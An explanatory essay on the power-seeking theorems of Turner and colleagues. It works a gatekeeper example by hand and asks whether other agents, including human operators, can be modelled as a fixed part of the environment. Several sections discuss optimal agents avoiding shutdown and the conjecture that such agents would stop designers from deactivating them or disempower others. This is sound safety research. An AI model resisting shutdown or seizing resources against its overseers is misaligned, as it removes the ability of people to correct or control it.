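# Treating other agents as part of the environment in power-seeking theorems

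## Models with one decision-maker and with several

A power-seeking theorem is a mathematical result about optimal behaviour across a wide range of goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the best-known ones in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They showed that in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it optimal to keep a range of options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. Their model has one agent. Everything else, including anything that might chase the agent or switch it off, is part of the environment, a fixed rule that determines the consequences of the agent's choices.

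Power matters mainly because of how it affects others. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they do not yet have a formal account of when or why such agents disempower anyone. Most readers want to draw conclusions about settings with several agents from theorems that model a single agent and its environment. Whether the theorems can support those conclusions depends on whether the other agents can be treated as part of the environment.

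Some agents can clearly be treated as part of the environment. Turner and colleagues apply their results to Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts hunt the player, and they treat the ghosts as part of the game's dynamics. This seems fine, since the ghosts run on a program that stays the same whatever the player's goal is. A human operator who can switch the agent off is harder to treat this way, because the operator remembers what the agent has done and may act differently after learning the agent's goal.

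Treating other agents as part of the environment is also common outside the power-seeking literature. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) describes it as the standard justification for using single-agent algorithms on multi-agent problems, and considers it correct when the other agents' behaviour is fixed but incorrect when all the agents are learning at once. Understanding how it affects the theorems requires both a model with one decision-maker and a model with several.

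### One agent and its environment

The single-agent model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a finite set of actions. A transition rule T gives, for each state s and action a, the probability T(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. T also does not depend on the date or the agent's goal, so the same action in the same state has the same chances at every time step and for every agent. This assumption seems harmless for a robot in a maze, but less so when the environment includes people.

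A reward function R defines the agent's goal. Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states, so R(s) is one number per state, and a goal in a world of five states is a list of five numbers. Garrido-Merchán's definition also lets the reward depend on the action and the next state. This difference matters when counting goals. With rewards on states, an agent can prefer one state to another, but it can prefer one way of reaching a state to another only if the state records how the agent got there.

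Turner and colleagues first define an environment without a reward function, then vary the reward function R. Because the environment stays fixed while the goals change, claims of the form "most goals make this action optimal" are meaningful.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, a set of MIT lecture notes, sorts policies by what information they can use. A history-dependent policy can use everything that has happened so far. A Markovian policy uses only the current state and the time, and a stationary policy uses the current state alone. A guard who checks passes only during the first hour has a Markovian policy that is not stationary (assuming the state does not include a clock). A guard who never readmits a visitor who once lied has a history-dependent policy. Policies can also be deterministic, with one action per state, or assign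 probabilities to several actions.

The value of a policy π from a state s is the total reward the agent can expect, with later rewards counting for less:

V(π, s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], where s₀ = s

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. An agent with γ near 0 cares about little beyond the next step, and an agent with γ near 1 is patient. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value at any state. Every finite MDP has at least one optimal policy that is both stationary and deterministic, so an agent alone needs neither memory nor dice. The optimal value V⋆ satisfies the Bellman equation,

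V⋆(s) = R(s) + γ · maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) · V⋆(s′)

which replaces a plan of unlimited length with one comparison per state: take the action whose successors are worth most on average.

As γ approaches 1, the discounted sum can grow without limit, so the usual substitute for perfectly patient agents is average reward. This is the long-run reward per step, and it equals the limit of (1 − γ) · V(π, s). Rewards in states the agent passes through only briefly do not affect this average. An average-optimal policy achieves the highest average from every state.

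### Several agents

Shapley (1953) introduced the model with more than one decision-maker in *Stochastic Games*. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Game theorists still call it a "stochastic game", while researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, tend to call it a "Markov game". The states are as before, but there are n players, and each player i has its own set of actions and reward function Rᵢ. All players see the state and choose their actions at the same moment, and the transition rule T(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) depends on all of their actions.

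Shapley's original version was narrower. According to *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021), it had two players, one won exactly what the other lost, and every step had a positive chance of ending play. If that chance is never below q and no single payoff exceeds M, the expected total is at most M + (1 − q)M + (1 − q)²M + …, which is M/q. A constant stopping chance q thus has the same effect on the expected total as a discount rate γ = 1 − q. The later paper *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* (1966) covers play that never ends, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Stochastic game* includes a version in which players receive their long-run average payoff.

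A Markov game with one player is an MDP. When n = 1, the list of simultaneous actions reduces to a single action and the list of reward functions to a single function, while the states and transition rule stay the same. Neyman's *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* treats MDPs as a special case of stochastic games. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* observes that a two-player game also reduces to an MDP if one player is a dummy, a player whose choices have no effect.

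With two players who both matter, "optimal policy" no longer means anything by itself, because what a player can earn depends on what the others do. The notion that replaces it is the best response. Hold the other players' policies at π₋ᵢ, and write Vᵢ for player i's value. Then πᵢ is a best response if

Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ, s) ≥ Vᵢ(π′, π₋ᵢ, s) for every state s and every alternative policy π′

Players are in a Nash equilibrium when each is best responding to all the others. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues, 2024) defines best response and Nash equilibrium for one-shot games, which are simpler because they have no state. Farina's notes include a proof that every finite discounted Markov game has a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies, though these policies may have to randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent can beat a player who always plays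 rock by always playing paper.

A game can have several equilibria that give the same player different rewards. So even when an equilibrium exists, "the optimal action for reward function R" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the other players behave, unlike in the single-agent case. This is a particular problem for power-seeking theorems, which compare how many reward functions make each action optimal. Treating the other players as part of the environment is attractive because it fixes their behavior, which makes "optimal" well defined again.

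Treating other agents as part of the environment also makes the problem easier to compute. In *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that finding even an approximate equilibrium in stationary policies is PPAD-complete. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a one-shot game, which they think is unlikely to have an efficient general algorithm. For one agent with a known transition rule, applying the Bellman equation repeatedly is enough.

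### The gate example

A reader can check all of this by hand in a small Markov game with two players (the agent and a gatekeeper) and five states (start, gate, L, R1 and R2).

| State | The agent's choice | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| start | go left or go right | L after left, gate after right |
| gate | name R1 or name R2 | whatever the gatekeeper's instruction assigns to that name |
| L | none that matters | L again, permanently |
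| R1 | none that matters | R1 again, permanently |
| R2 | none that matters | R2 again, permanently |

Players in a Markov game move simultaneously, so the gatekeeper cannot wait to hear which door the agent names. Its action at the gate is therefore an instruction that specifies which state follows if the agent names R1 and which follows if the agent names R2. For example, one instruction is "open whichever door the agent names", and another is "open R1 regardless". Each name can lead to any of the five states, so there are 25 instructions, including ones that send the agent to L or leave it at the gate. The gatekeeper's action has no effect in any state other than the gate. One could instead add two states in which the agent has already named a door and the gatekeeper then replies, but that would mean seven states and two more rewards to keep track of.

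A Markov game also needs a reward function for each player. Only the agent's reward function will vary here. The gatekeeper's reward can be zero in every state for now, which makes every gatekeeper policy a best response.

Suppose the gatekeeper always opens the named door. At the gate, the agent's best response is to name whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward. Back at the start, the two first moves have these discounted values:

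left: R(start) + γ/(1 − γ) · R(L)

right: R(start) + γ · R(gate) + γ²/(1 − γ) · max(R(R1), R(R2))

The reward at the start appears in both and cancels. Multiplying what is left by (1 − γ)/γ shows that right is better exactly when

(1 − γ) · R(gate) + γ · max(R(R1), R(R2)) > R(L)

If the rewards are 3 for start, 1 for gate, 4 for L, 5 for R1 and 2 for R2, the condition becomes 1 + 4γ > 4, so right is better when γ exceeds 3/4. When γ is below 3/4, the agent goes left even though R1 has the highest reward in the game, because it would lose more reward in the one step at the gate than it would later gain, after discounting, from being in R1 instead of L.

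The agent in the gate example maximises its long-run average reward, which depends only on the permanent end state it reaches. The single steps at the start and at the gate don't affect this average, so the agent earns R(L) by going left and the larger of R(R1) and R(R2) by going right.

Five distinct rewards can be assigned to the five states in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways. L, R1 and R2 each have the highest reward of the three in 40 of these assignments. Going left is optimal only in the 40 where L has the highest, and going right is optimal in the other 80. With distinct rewards there are no ties, and the counts are the same whichever five numbers are used, because only their order matters.

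The two-to-one majority arises because there are two end states on the right and one on the left, and the gatekeeper lets the agent choose freely between the two on the right. The majority also depends on the agent being patient. If γ is close enough to 0, the agent compares only the states it can reach in one step, gate and L, and going right is optimal in only 60 of the 120 assignments. The figure of 80 out of 120 counts goals and does not mean that an actual agent has a two-in-three chance of going right. Turner and colleagues likewise note about their own theorems that some arrangements of the rewards may be more likely in practice than others.

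In this version, the gatekeeper is hardly a player. Two push-button doors could replace it, so the agent's problem is an ordinary MDP. The problem is less simple when the gatekeeper tosses a coin, or wants to know the agent's goal before opening a door. From here on, only the gatekeeper changes, and 80 to 40 is the baseline for comparison.

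## What the power-seeking theorems prove and assume

The count of 80 to 40 in the gate example came from checking every way of assigning five rewards to five states. This is impractical for larger problems, since 20 states allow more than 10¹⁸ assignments. Turner and colleagues prove their majority results without counting, by comparing the futures available on each side of a choice. They show that if one side's futures include a relabelled version of the other side's, at least as many assignments favour the first side as the second. The central results in the version published at NeurIPS 2021, a machine-learning conference, are Propositions 6.6 and 6.9, Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14.

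### Visit distributions and POWER

Two policies that lead to the same future are equally good for every goal, so the theorems compare futures rather than policies. Fix a starting state s and a policy π. The visit distribution f(π, s) is a list with one number per state, giving the expected number of visits to that state, where a visit at time t counts as γᵗ:

f(π, s) = E[ e(s₀) + γ·e(s₁) + γ²·e(s₂) + … ], where s₀ = s

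Here e(x) is the list with a 1 for state x and a 0 for every other state. The agent is in exactly one state at each step, so the numbers in any visit distribution add up to 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying each state's number by its reward and adding the products gives the value of the policy, V(π, s) = f(π, s) · R. The transition rule determines f, the goal determines R, and only this multiplication combines them.

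F(s) is the set of all visit distributions the agent can produce from s with a stationary deterministic policy. When the gatekeeper always opens the named door, F(start) has three members:

| Plan | start | gate | L | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1 | 0 | γ/(1 − γ) | 0 | 0 |
| right, then R1 | 1 | γ | 0 | γ²/(1 − γ) | 0 |
| right, then R2 | 1 | γ | 0 | 0 | γ²/(1 − γ) |

There are four policies but only three rows, because the two policies that go left differ only in what they would do at the gate, which they never reach.

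Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution non-dominated if it is the unique best choice for some reward function at some discount rate, and dominated otherwise. They write F_nd(s) for the set of non-dominated ones. For example, an agent that can move freely between two rooms could alternate between them forever, but this visit distribution is dominated because the agent would never do strictly better this way than by staying in the better room.

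For agents that maximise average reward, the recurrent state distribution (RSD) plays the same role. It is the long-run share of time a policy spends in each state, and it equals the limit of (1 − γ) · f(π, s) as γ approaches 1. From the start there are three possible RSDs, with all the time spent in L, R1 or R2. The start and the gate have a share of zero because the agent passes through each only once.

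POWER measures how well an agent could do from a state, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[ V⋆(s) − R(s) ]

E is the average over reward functions drawn from a chosen distribution, and V⋆(s) is the optimal value of state s under each one. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1 and puts it on the scale of a single step's reward.

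Suppose each state's reward is an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1. Then L has POWER 1/2, the average of one draw, and the gate has POWER 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The POWER of the start rises from 2/3 when γ is near 0 to 3/4 when γ is 1. One action seeks POWER compared with another if it leads to higher expected POWER at the next step, so going right seeks POWER compared with going left.

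POWER is defined using the optimal value V⋆, so it assumes the agent finds the best policy, however obscure. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has the reader picking the winning lottery ticket, although nobody would say the reader has the power to win. In an appendix, they sketch a version of POWER for agents that know only some of the policies open to them, but the theorems are about optimal agents.

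### Copies, orbits and "most"

One set of visit distributions contains a copy of another if swapping some pairs of states turns every member of the second set into a member of the first. The proof will use the fact that applying this swap, written φ, twice returns every state to its original place. For visit distributions, the same swap must work at every discount rate. In the gate example, the set of RSDs is {R1, R2} on the right and {L} on the left. Swapping L and R1 turns the left set into part of the right set, so the right contains a copy of the left.

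The orbit of a reward function is the set of reward functions that result from reassigning its values among the states. In the five-state gate example, the orbit has 120 members if all the rewards are different, and five if one state has reward 1 and the others have reward 0. In the second case, a patient agent does better going left if the 1 is on L, and right if it is on R1 or R2. Both directions are equally good if the 1 is on the start or the gate.

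Ties like these are why "for most reward functions" needs an exact definition. Turner and colleagues describe it as a vote in which every member of an orbit takes part. An inequality f₁ ≥ f₂ holds for most reward functions, written f₁ ≥most f₂, if in every orbit

(number of members with f₁ > f₂) ≥ (number of members with f₁ < f₂)

So at least half of each orbit must agree, not counting ties. This is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most", since an even split satisfies it, as does an orbit made up entirely of ties. To rule out the possibility that every orbit is evenly split or entirely tied, each theorem has an extra clause giving conditions under which the reverse inequality, ≤most, fails.

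The definition also covers uncertainty about the goal. The members of the orbit are then probability distributions over reward functions. If the rewards of all states are drawn independently from one distribution, reassigning them among states leaves the overall distribution unchanged, so the orbit has only one member. A claim about most members of the orbit is then a claim about that one distribution.

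Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that a vote among rearranged goals reveals little about how any given agent will behave, because the agent maximises its own rewards, not rearrangements of them. This objection does not affect the mathematics, because neither the vote nor the count of 80 to 40 is a probability. Turner and colleagues say that their conclusion about an arbitrary reward function holds without prior information, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

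### The four results

Proposition 6.6 compares the POWER of two states. If F(s) contains a copy of F_nd(s′), then

POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ) for every γ from 0 to 1

If F_nd(s) also has a member outside the copy, the reverse fails for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, available in the same state s. Write F(s | a) for the visit distributions of policies that choose a in s, and suppose F(s | a) contains a copy of F(s | a′). If the agent can never return to s after choosing a′, then a leads to at least as much expected POWER as a′ for most reward functions. There is also a conclusion about optimal behaviour, which needs a different condition: the agent must have no way of reaching the states that a and a′ open up except by choosing one of them in s, or an action with identical consequences. Then

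P(a is optimal in s) ≥most P(a′ is optimal in s) for every γ from 0 to 1

For a single known reward function, each of these probabilities is either 0 or 1. If action a offers a non-dominated visit distribution outside the copy, the reverse inequalities fail for γ strictly between 0 and 1.

Neither proposition applies directly to the choice between the gate and L. The agent reaches L in one step but needs two to reach R1 or R2, and no exchange of states turns a one-step route into a two-step route. If the rewards are 0, 11, 16, 19 and 20 and γ is 1/2, going right is better exactly when the average of R(gate) and the larger of R(R1) and R(R2) exceeds R(L). Going left is optimal in 70 of the 120 ways to arrange these rewards, and going right in the other 50. Most of the rewards are high and one is very low, so in most arrangements the loss from averaging in the gate's reward outweighs the gain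 from having an extra choice.

The gate still has more POWER than L, 18 against 13.2 when averaged over the same 120 arrangements. So most of these goals make it optimal to take the action that leads to less POWER. Turner and colleagues prove with an example of their own that the action leading to more POWER can be less likely to be optimal. In their example, two actions lead to states with POWER 3/4 and 2/3, and the action leading to the 3/4 state is optimal with probability only 1/3. Proving that an action tends to seek POWER therefore doesn't prove that it tends to be optimal, or vice versa.

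Adding a corridor between the start and L fixes the problem, because both routes then take two steps. Swapping the corridor with the gate, and L with R1, turns the left plan into "right, then R1". Proposition 6.9 now applies, so going right is optimal for most reward functions however impatient the agent is. Proposition 6.6 also applies, so the gate has at least as much POWER as the corridor for most reward functions.

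Theorem 6.13 covers agents that maximise average reward, and it doesn't need the corridor, since single steps don't affect the average. Let D and D′ be two sets of RSDs available from s. Suppose that D contains a copy of D′, and that the non-dominated RSDs outside both sets share no states with the RSDs inside them. Then

P(some RSD in D is optimal) ≥most P(some RSD in D′ is optimal)

If D contains a non-dominated RSD outside the copy, the reverse does not hold. In the gate example, D is {R1, R2} and D′ is {L}. Swapping L and R1 turns D′ into {R1}, which is the copy inside D. R2 lies outside that copy, and there are no other RSDs. Going right therefore wins the vote, which matches the earlier count of 80 to 40.

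Theorem 6.13 is about where the agent ends up, and more than one first move may lead there. At the start of the gate example, though, each destination can be reached by only one first move. Turner and colleagues suggest that states like this are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions.

Corollary 6.14 is the result about shutdown. Suppose the agent can be sure of reaching a state x and staying there forever, and that the same is true of at least one other state. Then

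P(some RSD other than "always x" is optimal) ≥most P("always x" is optimal)

A third such state is enough for the reverse to fail. The corollary doesn't imply that the agent avoids entering x, since a robot may well pass through the centre of a room even if it tends not to idle there forever. But if x is a shutdown state the agent can never leave, entering it means staying there, so for most reward functions a patient optimal agent has reason to stay out. If L stands for shutdown in the gate example, the agent avoids shutdown in the 80 assignments where going right is optimal.

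### Why the proof works

The proof pairs each goal that favours left with a different goal that favours right. F_left and F_right are the sets of futures available after moving left and right, and best(A, R) is the highest value that any future in the set A has under the reward function R. Applying the same relabelling φ to the futures and the rewards doesn't change this highest value, so best(A, R) = best(φA, φR).

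Now suppose left beats right for R, and F_right contains a copy of F_left under the exchange φ. Then

best(F_left, φR) = best(φF_left, R) ≤ best(F_right, R) < best(F_left, R) = best(φF_left, φR) ≤ best(F_right, φR)

Both equals signs are relabelling, and the first uses the fact that φ is its own inverse. Both ≤ signs hold because φF_left is part of F_right, and adding futures to a set can't make its best member worse. The < sign is the assumption that left beats right for R. Comparing the two ends of the chain shows that right beats left for φR.

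In the gate example, let the rewards be 3 for the start, 1 for the gate, 5 for L, 4 for R1 and 2 for R2. A patient agent earns 5 on the left and 4 on the right. Swapping the rewards for L and R1 changes this to 4 on the left and 5 on the right. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so at least as many goals favour right as left.

This pairing matches the 40 assignments in which L has the highest of the three permanent rewards with the 40 in which R1 does, so it accounts for only half of the 80. Exchanging L with R2 instead matches the same 40 with the other half, in which R2 has the highest. Together, the two exchanges give the two-to-one majority. Turner and colleagues ask whether an environment with a million such exchanges must have stronger incentives than an environment with one, but leave the question to future work.

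The proof depends on the environment being the same for both reward functions. Each ≤ sign compares the futures available to an agent with goal φR with those available to an agent with goal R. The chain uses the same F_left and F_right for both agents, which is valid because only the rewards have changed. If the gatekeeper treated the agents differently, each agent would have its own version of F_left and F_right. Both inequalities would then require the copy to hold from one agent's version to the other's, so a copy within a single version would not be enough.

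An optimal action must also beat any third option, which is why Theorem 6.13 has its condition about shared states. Suppose the start had a third exit, where a coin toss sends the agent permanently to either R1 or a new state X. Let L be worth 10, X be worth 15, and R1 and R2 be worth 0. The coin toss is then worth 7.5, so left is best. After L and R1 exchange rewards, right is worth 10 but the coin toss is worth 12.5, so the goal that favoured left is no longer paired with one that favours right. The exchange does not change the value of third options that share no states with the options being compared.

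### The premises

| Premise | Where it enters | In the gate example |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states | Every orbit is finite, so its members can vote | Five states |
| Full observability | A policy chooses actions on the basis of the true state | The agent knows when it is at the gate |
| Stationarity | One transition rule generates every step of a visit distribution | The gatekeeper follows the same instruction at every time step |
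| Goal-independence | The same visit distributions serve every reward function | The gatekeeper opens the named door whatever the agent wants |
| Copy | Both ≤ signs in the proof | Exchanging L with R1 |
| Disjoint supports (Theorem 6.13 only) | The exchange doesn't change the value of third options | There are no third options |

The theorems also assume that the agent is optimal. Turner and colleagues write that most real-world tasks are only partially observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over.

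The copy and disjoint-support conditions appear in the theorems themselves, so anyone applying the results has to check them. Finiteness, observability and stationarity are part of the standard definition of an MDP. Goal-independence is easier to miss because Turner and colleagues never state it as a separate assumption. It follows from their starting point, a "rewardless MDP", whose transition rule T(s, a) does not take the reward function R as an input. This notation cannot describe an environment that reacts to the agent's goal, so the theorems don't need a condition to rule one out.

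Applying Theorem 6.13 to an environment with people in it means assuming that those people behave the same way whatever the agent's goal. This assumption is not among the theorem's stated conditions, so a reader who checks only those will miss it.

### Chance was excluded at first, but not in the published version

The theorems no longer require deterministic dynamics, where each action in a given state has exactly one possible outcome. The earliest version, *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, December 2019), begins from a "rewardless deterministic MDP" and also assumes that the rewards of different states are independent draws from one continuous distribution.

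The published version drops both restrictions. It uses orbits instead of assuming independent draws, so the results hold for any reward function. The transition rule now gives probabilities, and the definitions change to match. For example, two actions are equivalent if they lead to the same probabilities over next states, and Proposition 6.9 compares the *expected* POWER after each action. Turner and colleagues introduce RSDs, which generalise the cycles in a deterministic graph to environments that may involve chance.

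The proof works unchanged in random environments. A visit distribution there is an average over the paths the agent might take, but it is still a list of numbers to multiply by the rewards, and the chain of inequalities uses nothing else. Randomness can make a copy harder to find, because the exchange has to match probabilities as well as routes. Turner and colleagues name irregular randomness as a difficulty for Theorem 6.13.

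Simplified restatements can make the theorems seem more restrictive than they are. Thorstad treats each act as a function from one state to the next, which rules out chance in the environment. In a footnote, Thorstad also mentions a restriction to deterministic policies and says that, as far as Thorstad knows, the simplifications don't affect the argument. That seems right for Thorstad's purposes, but treating acts as functions excludes a gatekeeper who tosses coins, which the published theorems allow as long as their other premises hold.

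### Pac-Man and its ghosts

The published paper already includes a case with other agents in the environment. In the Pac-Man position Turner and colleagues consider, going left kills the player immediately, while the other directions lead to thousands of RSDs. Death puts the player in a permanent "game over" state that shows the final configuration of the board. By Corollary 6.14, not going left yields a higher average reward for most reward functions.

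Turner and colleagues keep Pac-Man's dynamics but discard its score, and most of the reward functions they consider have little to do with collecting dots. Some give the highest reward to the "game over" state on the left, and an agent with such a reward function would walk into the ghost. These reward functions are in the minority because the board offers so many other places to end up.

The ghosts count as part of the dynamics only if the state records their positions and anything else that affects their next moves. They must also behave the same way whether the player wants to survive or be caught. The paper comes closest to stating this goal-independence in the example's caption, with the words "Fixing the dynamics, as the reward function varies".

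The theorem would still apply if a person controlled the ghosts by a fixed rule, because the proof doesn't depend on whether a transition rule comes from physics or from someone's habits. The proof also supports no conclusion about whether the ghosts are better or worse off when the player survives.

### The conjecture about harm to others

Turner and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that very patient optimal agents tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. They extrapolate from the shutdown results they discuss just before this. There, they imagine designers who start out in control of an agent and plan to deactivate it if it misbehaves. If the agent maximises average reward, they argue, it would generally stop the designers from deactivating it if it could.

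They do point to earlier research on agents whose objectives refer directly to a human's influence. That research used empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions affect what it later observes. In a two-player game, an agent that minimised the human's empowerment behaved like an adversary, while agents that maximised it were helpful. These experiments show that disempowering the human is bad for the human, but not whether an agent pursuing an unrelated goal would do it.

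Thorstad objects that the conjecture comes "without extended argument" and finds gaps in two possible arguments for it. The first, based on keeping options open, would have to show that taking control from humans preserves the agent's options. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that it might instead remove some, by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. The second is based on POWER itself, but POWER is only the ability to achieve one's own goals, whatever they are, so an agent could seek it to help humanity or save the whales.

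Thorstad is right that the theorems don't fill this gap. POWER averages only one agent's optimal value. A result about disempowerment would need to include a second player with its own rewards and compare what that player can achieve before and after the agent acts. In the gate example, the agent has more POWER after going right than after going left, but the gatekeeper loses nothing because its reward is zero in every state.

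## Fixing the other players' policies

Fixing every other player's policy turns a Markov game into an MDP for the remaining player. The count of 80 to 40 in the gate example relied on this, since it assumed a gatekeeper who always opens the named door. Because that gatekeeper never randomises, the consequences of each action were easy to determine. When the other players randomise, the agent has to average over their possible actions.

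### Averaging over the other players' actions

Pick one player, i, and give each of the others a stationary policy. In state s, the others together take the actions a₋ᵢ with probability π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s), which is the product of their individual probabilities if they randomise independently. If player i takes action aᵢ, each combination a₋ᵢ leads to s′ with probability T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ). The overall chance of reaching s′ is the weighted average of these, summed over all the combinations a₋ᵢ:

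Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

If player i's reward depends on what the others do, it needs the same treatment:

Rᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · Rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states, so the second average has no effect. R1 is worth the same to the agent however the gatekeeper came to open that door. This helps with the theorems because the agent's goal remains a list with one number per state, and rearranging the list doesn't change Tᵢ.

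The induced MDP consists of Tᵢ and Rᵢ together with the game's states, player i's actions and the discount rate. Garrido-Merchán defines it in Proposition 7.11, and *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) gives the same construction.

For this to be an MDP, the probabilities of the next states must add up to 1. Swapping the order of the two sums shows that they do:

Σₛ′ Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · [ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ] = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) = 1

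The bracket equals 1 because T is itself a transition rule. Tᵢ must also depend only on s and aᵢ, which it does because the other players look only at the current state. A guard who checks passes only during the first hour would break this condition, because the average over the guard's actions changes after that hour and no single Tᵢ describes both periods. A player with a memory also breaks it, unless the state includes that memory.

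It remains to show that solving the induced MDP solves player i's problem in the game. Consider any path of states and player i's own actions. Its probability in the game is a sum over everything the others might do along the way. Each of their choices affects only one step, so the sum splits into a separate average for each step, and each average is Tᵢ. Every path therefore has the same probability in the game as in the induced MDP. The expected rewards match as well, so for every policy πᵢ and every state s,

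Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ, s) in the game = V(πᵢ, s) in the induced MDP

Player i's optimal policies in the induced MDP are exactly its best responses to π₋ᵢ, because each policy has the same expected return in the MDP as in the game against π₋ᵢ. The same holds for long-run average reward, which also depends only on the probabilities of paths.

Yongacoglu and colleagues use this equivalence to test whether a policy is a best response. In each state, they subtract the policy's value from the optimal value in the induced MDP. The policy is a best response exactly when the largest of these differences is zero.

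Every finite MDP has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, so player i always has a best response of this kind. Zhu and Lin show that this remains true even if player i can use the whole history of play. This is consistent with some games having only randomised equilibria. Against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, every policy is a best response, including always playing rock. Randomising doesn't increase the player's own payoff while the opponent's policy is fixed, but it is needed to keep that policy a best response.

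### A gatekeeper who sometimes opens the other door

Suppose the gatekeeper opens the named door with probability p and the other door with probability 1 − p. Of the 25 available instructions, this policy uses two. It gives probability p to "open whichever door the agent names" and 1 − p to "open the door the agent doesn't name". Averaging over them gives the induced transition rule at the gate:

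| The agent's action | Chance of R1 | Chance of R2 |
|---|---|---|
| name R1 | p | 1 − p |
| name R2 | 1 − p | p |

The rest of the transition rule is the same as before.

Suppose the rewards are 4 for L, 5 for R1 and 2 for R2, and the agent maximises its long-run average reward as before. Naming R1 earns 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p on average, and naming R2 earns 5 − 3p. Going right is best if either average exceeds 4, which happens when p is above 2/3 or below 1/3. When p is below 1/3, the agent gets R1 most of the time by naming R2. Between 1/3 and 2/3, the gatekeeper is too unpredictable and the agent does better going left.

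The agent has the same goal and the game has the same rules for every value of p. The gatekeeper's policy alone determines which first move is best. (How p affects the count over all goals is a separate matter, which comes later.)

Averaging also discards information about the gatekeeper. A gatekeeper who ignores the agent and tosses a fair coin between R1 and R2 produces the same table as one who follows the rule above with p = 1/2. The induced MDP also leaves out the gatekeeper's reward function, so we can't tell from it whether the gatekeeper would prefer to act differently.

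### When the other players draw a policy and keep it

The gatekeeper above tosses a new coin at every visit. A gatekeeper could instead toss once before play begins and use the result to choose a policy for the whole game. In the gate example this makes no difference, because the agent passes through the gate at most once.

Averaging the gatekeeper's policies state by state can give the wrong probability when there are two gates in a row. If the gatekeeper is equally likely to open every gate or none, the agent gets through both with probability 1/2. State-by-state averaging treats the gates as independent, each opening with probability 1/2, which gives 1/4. Zhu and Lin show that this kind of averaging can give the wrong value in games with several states.

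The agent can also learn about a kept policy. Suppose R1 and R2 lead back to the gate instead of being permanent, and the agent wants to be in R1. The gatekeeper is equally likely to be obliging, always opening the named door, or contrary, always opening the other one. The agent can tell which after one request, and can then reach R1 every time. In the averaged problem, each request leads to R1 half the time, whichever door the agent names. To do better than that when the policy is kept, the agent must remember how its first request turned out, because the gate looks the same on every visit.

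Zhu and Lin also prove that averaging is harmless in a repeated game, which has only one state, if each policy the opponent might draw is stationary. The result depends on their assumption that the agent's own policy is stationary too. For example, suppose an opponent has drawn either "always heads" or "always tails", each equally likely, and the agent earns 1 for each correct guess. Without memory, the agent is right half the time on average. With memory, it is right every time after the first round. Averaging therefore gives the correct value for an agent without memory but underestimates what an agent with memory can earn.

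The agent's real problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The full state is a pair (s, k), where k is the policy the other players drew, and the agent sees only s. While k stays fixed, s changes according to the transition rule that k induces. The power-seeking theorems assume full observability, so they don't apply directly.

The standard way to recover an MDP is to replace the hidden part with the agent's beliefs about it. Suppose an obliging gatekeeper opens the named door 90% of the time and a contrary one 10% of the time. An agent that starts out 50% confident that the gatekeeper is obliging will be 90% confident after getting the door it named once, and about 98.8% confident after getting it twice. These beliefs contain everything in the history that helps predict what comes next, so states and beliefs together form an MDP. But a belief can be any number between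 0 and 1, so this MDP may have infinitely many states, and the theorems assume finitely many.

It can also be much harder to solve than an MDP with finitely many states. Zhu and Lin show that finding a best response to a policy drawn in this way is as hard as solving contextual MDPs, which are POMDPs whose hidden part never changes. No algorithm can optimally solve every POMDP with an unlimited horizon. It is an open question whether this is also true of contextual MDPs, but Zhu and Lin report a common conjecture that contextual MDPs are not much easier than POMDPs.

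### Recomputing the induced MDP as the players change

Researchers use the reduction to approximate equilibria in games that are too large to solve directly. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) builds on policy-space response oracles (PSRO), in which each player starts with a small pool of policies. In every round, an algorithm assigns probabilities to the policies in each pool, and each player trains a new policy against the resulting mixtures of the other players' policies. The new policies then join the pools. During training, each player treats the others' mixtures as part of the environment, so it is solving an induced MDP.

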